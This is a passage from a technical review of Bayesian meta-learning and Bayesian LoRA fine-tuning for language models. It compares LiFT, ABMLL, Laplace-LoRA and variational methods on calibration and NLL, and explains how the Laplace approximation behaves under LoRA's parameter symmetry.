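LiFT's strongest result is its NLL on ethos-race, a task with two possible answers. MAML and ABML do about as badly there as a fifty-fifty guess (0.69), and LiFT more than halves that NLL with either one or three Gaussians. On superglue-cb the gains are smaller, and LiFT with three Gaussians has a worse NLL than MAML. If the posterior had several important peaks, adding Gaussians should consistently help, but it does not. Two tasks without error bars are too little evidence to determine how much the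 number of Gaussians matters.

Both tasks are among the 15 in ABMLL's main setting, where a much larger model had an average ECE of 0.262. The setups differ in many ways, and this gap is another reason not to compare ECE values across the two papers.

It is also unclear where LiFT's improvement comes from. Removing the noise from its updates reduced the score on the main classification split from 64.1 to 63.6 with K = 5, and removing the learned prior at test time reduced it to 63.4. The procedure samples a posterior only because of the noise, so comparing NLL with and without it would be more informative than these scores.

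### Laplace and variational LoRA for a single task

Other methods estimate uncertainty for a single fine-tuning task, without learning a prior from related tasks. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Adam Yang and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation to fine-tuned LoRA weights. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves those weights unchanged, so one could also apply it to Reptile's adapted weights.

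*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for Bayesian LoRA methods, describes the Laplace approximation. The method centres a Gaussian on the fine-tuned weights, with covariance (F + λI)<sup>−1</sup>, where F is the Fisher matrix in K-FAC form and λ is the prior precision. It then replaces the model with its linear approximation around those weights, which gives a Gaussian over the answer scores. Finally, it averages the predictions over samples of those scores, a step that ABMLL omits.

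The linear approximation is especially useful for LoRA, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. Suppose both are single numbers equal to 1. The data determine only the product, so the Gaussian is wide along the direction where b rises and a falls. A sample at b = 2 and a = 0 has a product of 0, which removes the correction. In the linear model, the same sample still gives 1, so variation along the poorly determined direction doesn't distort the predictions.

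The approximate posterior is centred on a maximum-likelihood fit, but its width depends on a prior, the same mismatch as in the Alzheimer's model. With few examples, λ determines the width in most directions, and a single-task method cannot learn λ from other tasks.

Variational methods adjust the width of the posterior during fine-tuning. BLoB, which Yibin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a mean-field Gaussian over the LoRA parameters. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) restricts variational inference to a small subspace to avoid the many additional parameters that earlier methods need. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also works in a smaller space, where the KL term has a closed form. It reports better NLL than its competitors, strong calibration under distribution shift, and competitive accuracy.

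Researchers still disagree about how well the older approximations work. *GPan-LoRA* (ICML 2026) states that approximate inference for Bayesian LoRA often leaves predictions overconfident when the data shift, and proposes a Gaussian process instead. ABMLL's ECE on LegalBench is consistent with that concern, although ABMLL is a meta-learner.

The direct follow-up to ABMLL, *Decoupling Generalization and Adaptation in Meta-Learning for Large Language Models* (Vetcha, Xu and Liu, 2026), focuses on performance. Vetcha et al. argue that ABMLL uses the same parameters to generalise across tasks and to adapt quickly to one. Their method uses separate parameters for each, and it outperforms earlier meta-learners on reasoning, mathematics, medical and coding benchmarks. They make no claim about calibration in the abstract. Separate parameters might also improve ABML's posterior, since ABML uses its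 prior as the starting point for adaptation.

The models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. Kim and Hospedales tested models with up to three billion weights, Zhang and colleagues up to eight billion, and *Bayesian-LoRA* up to 30 billion, in a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each word. Larger models may need different values of β, because the KL divergence grows with the number of adapted weights while the number of labelled examples stays at ten.
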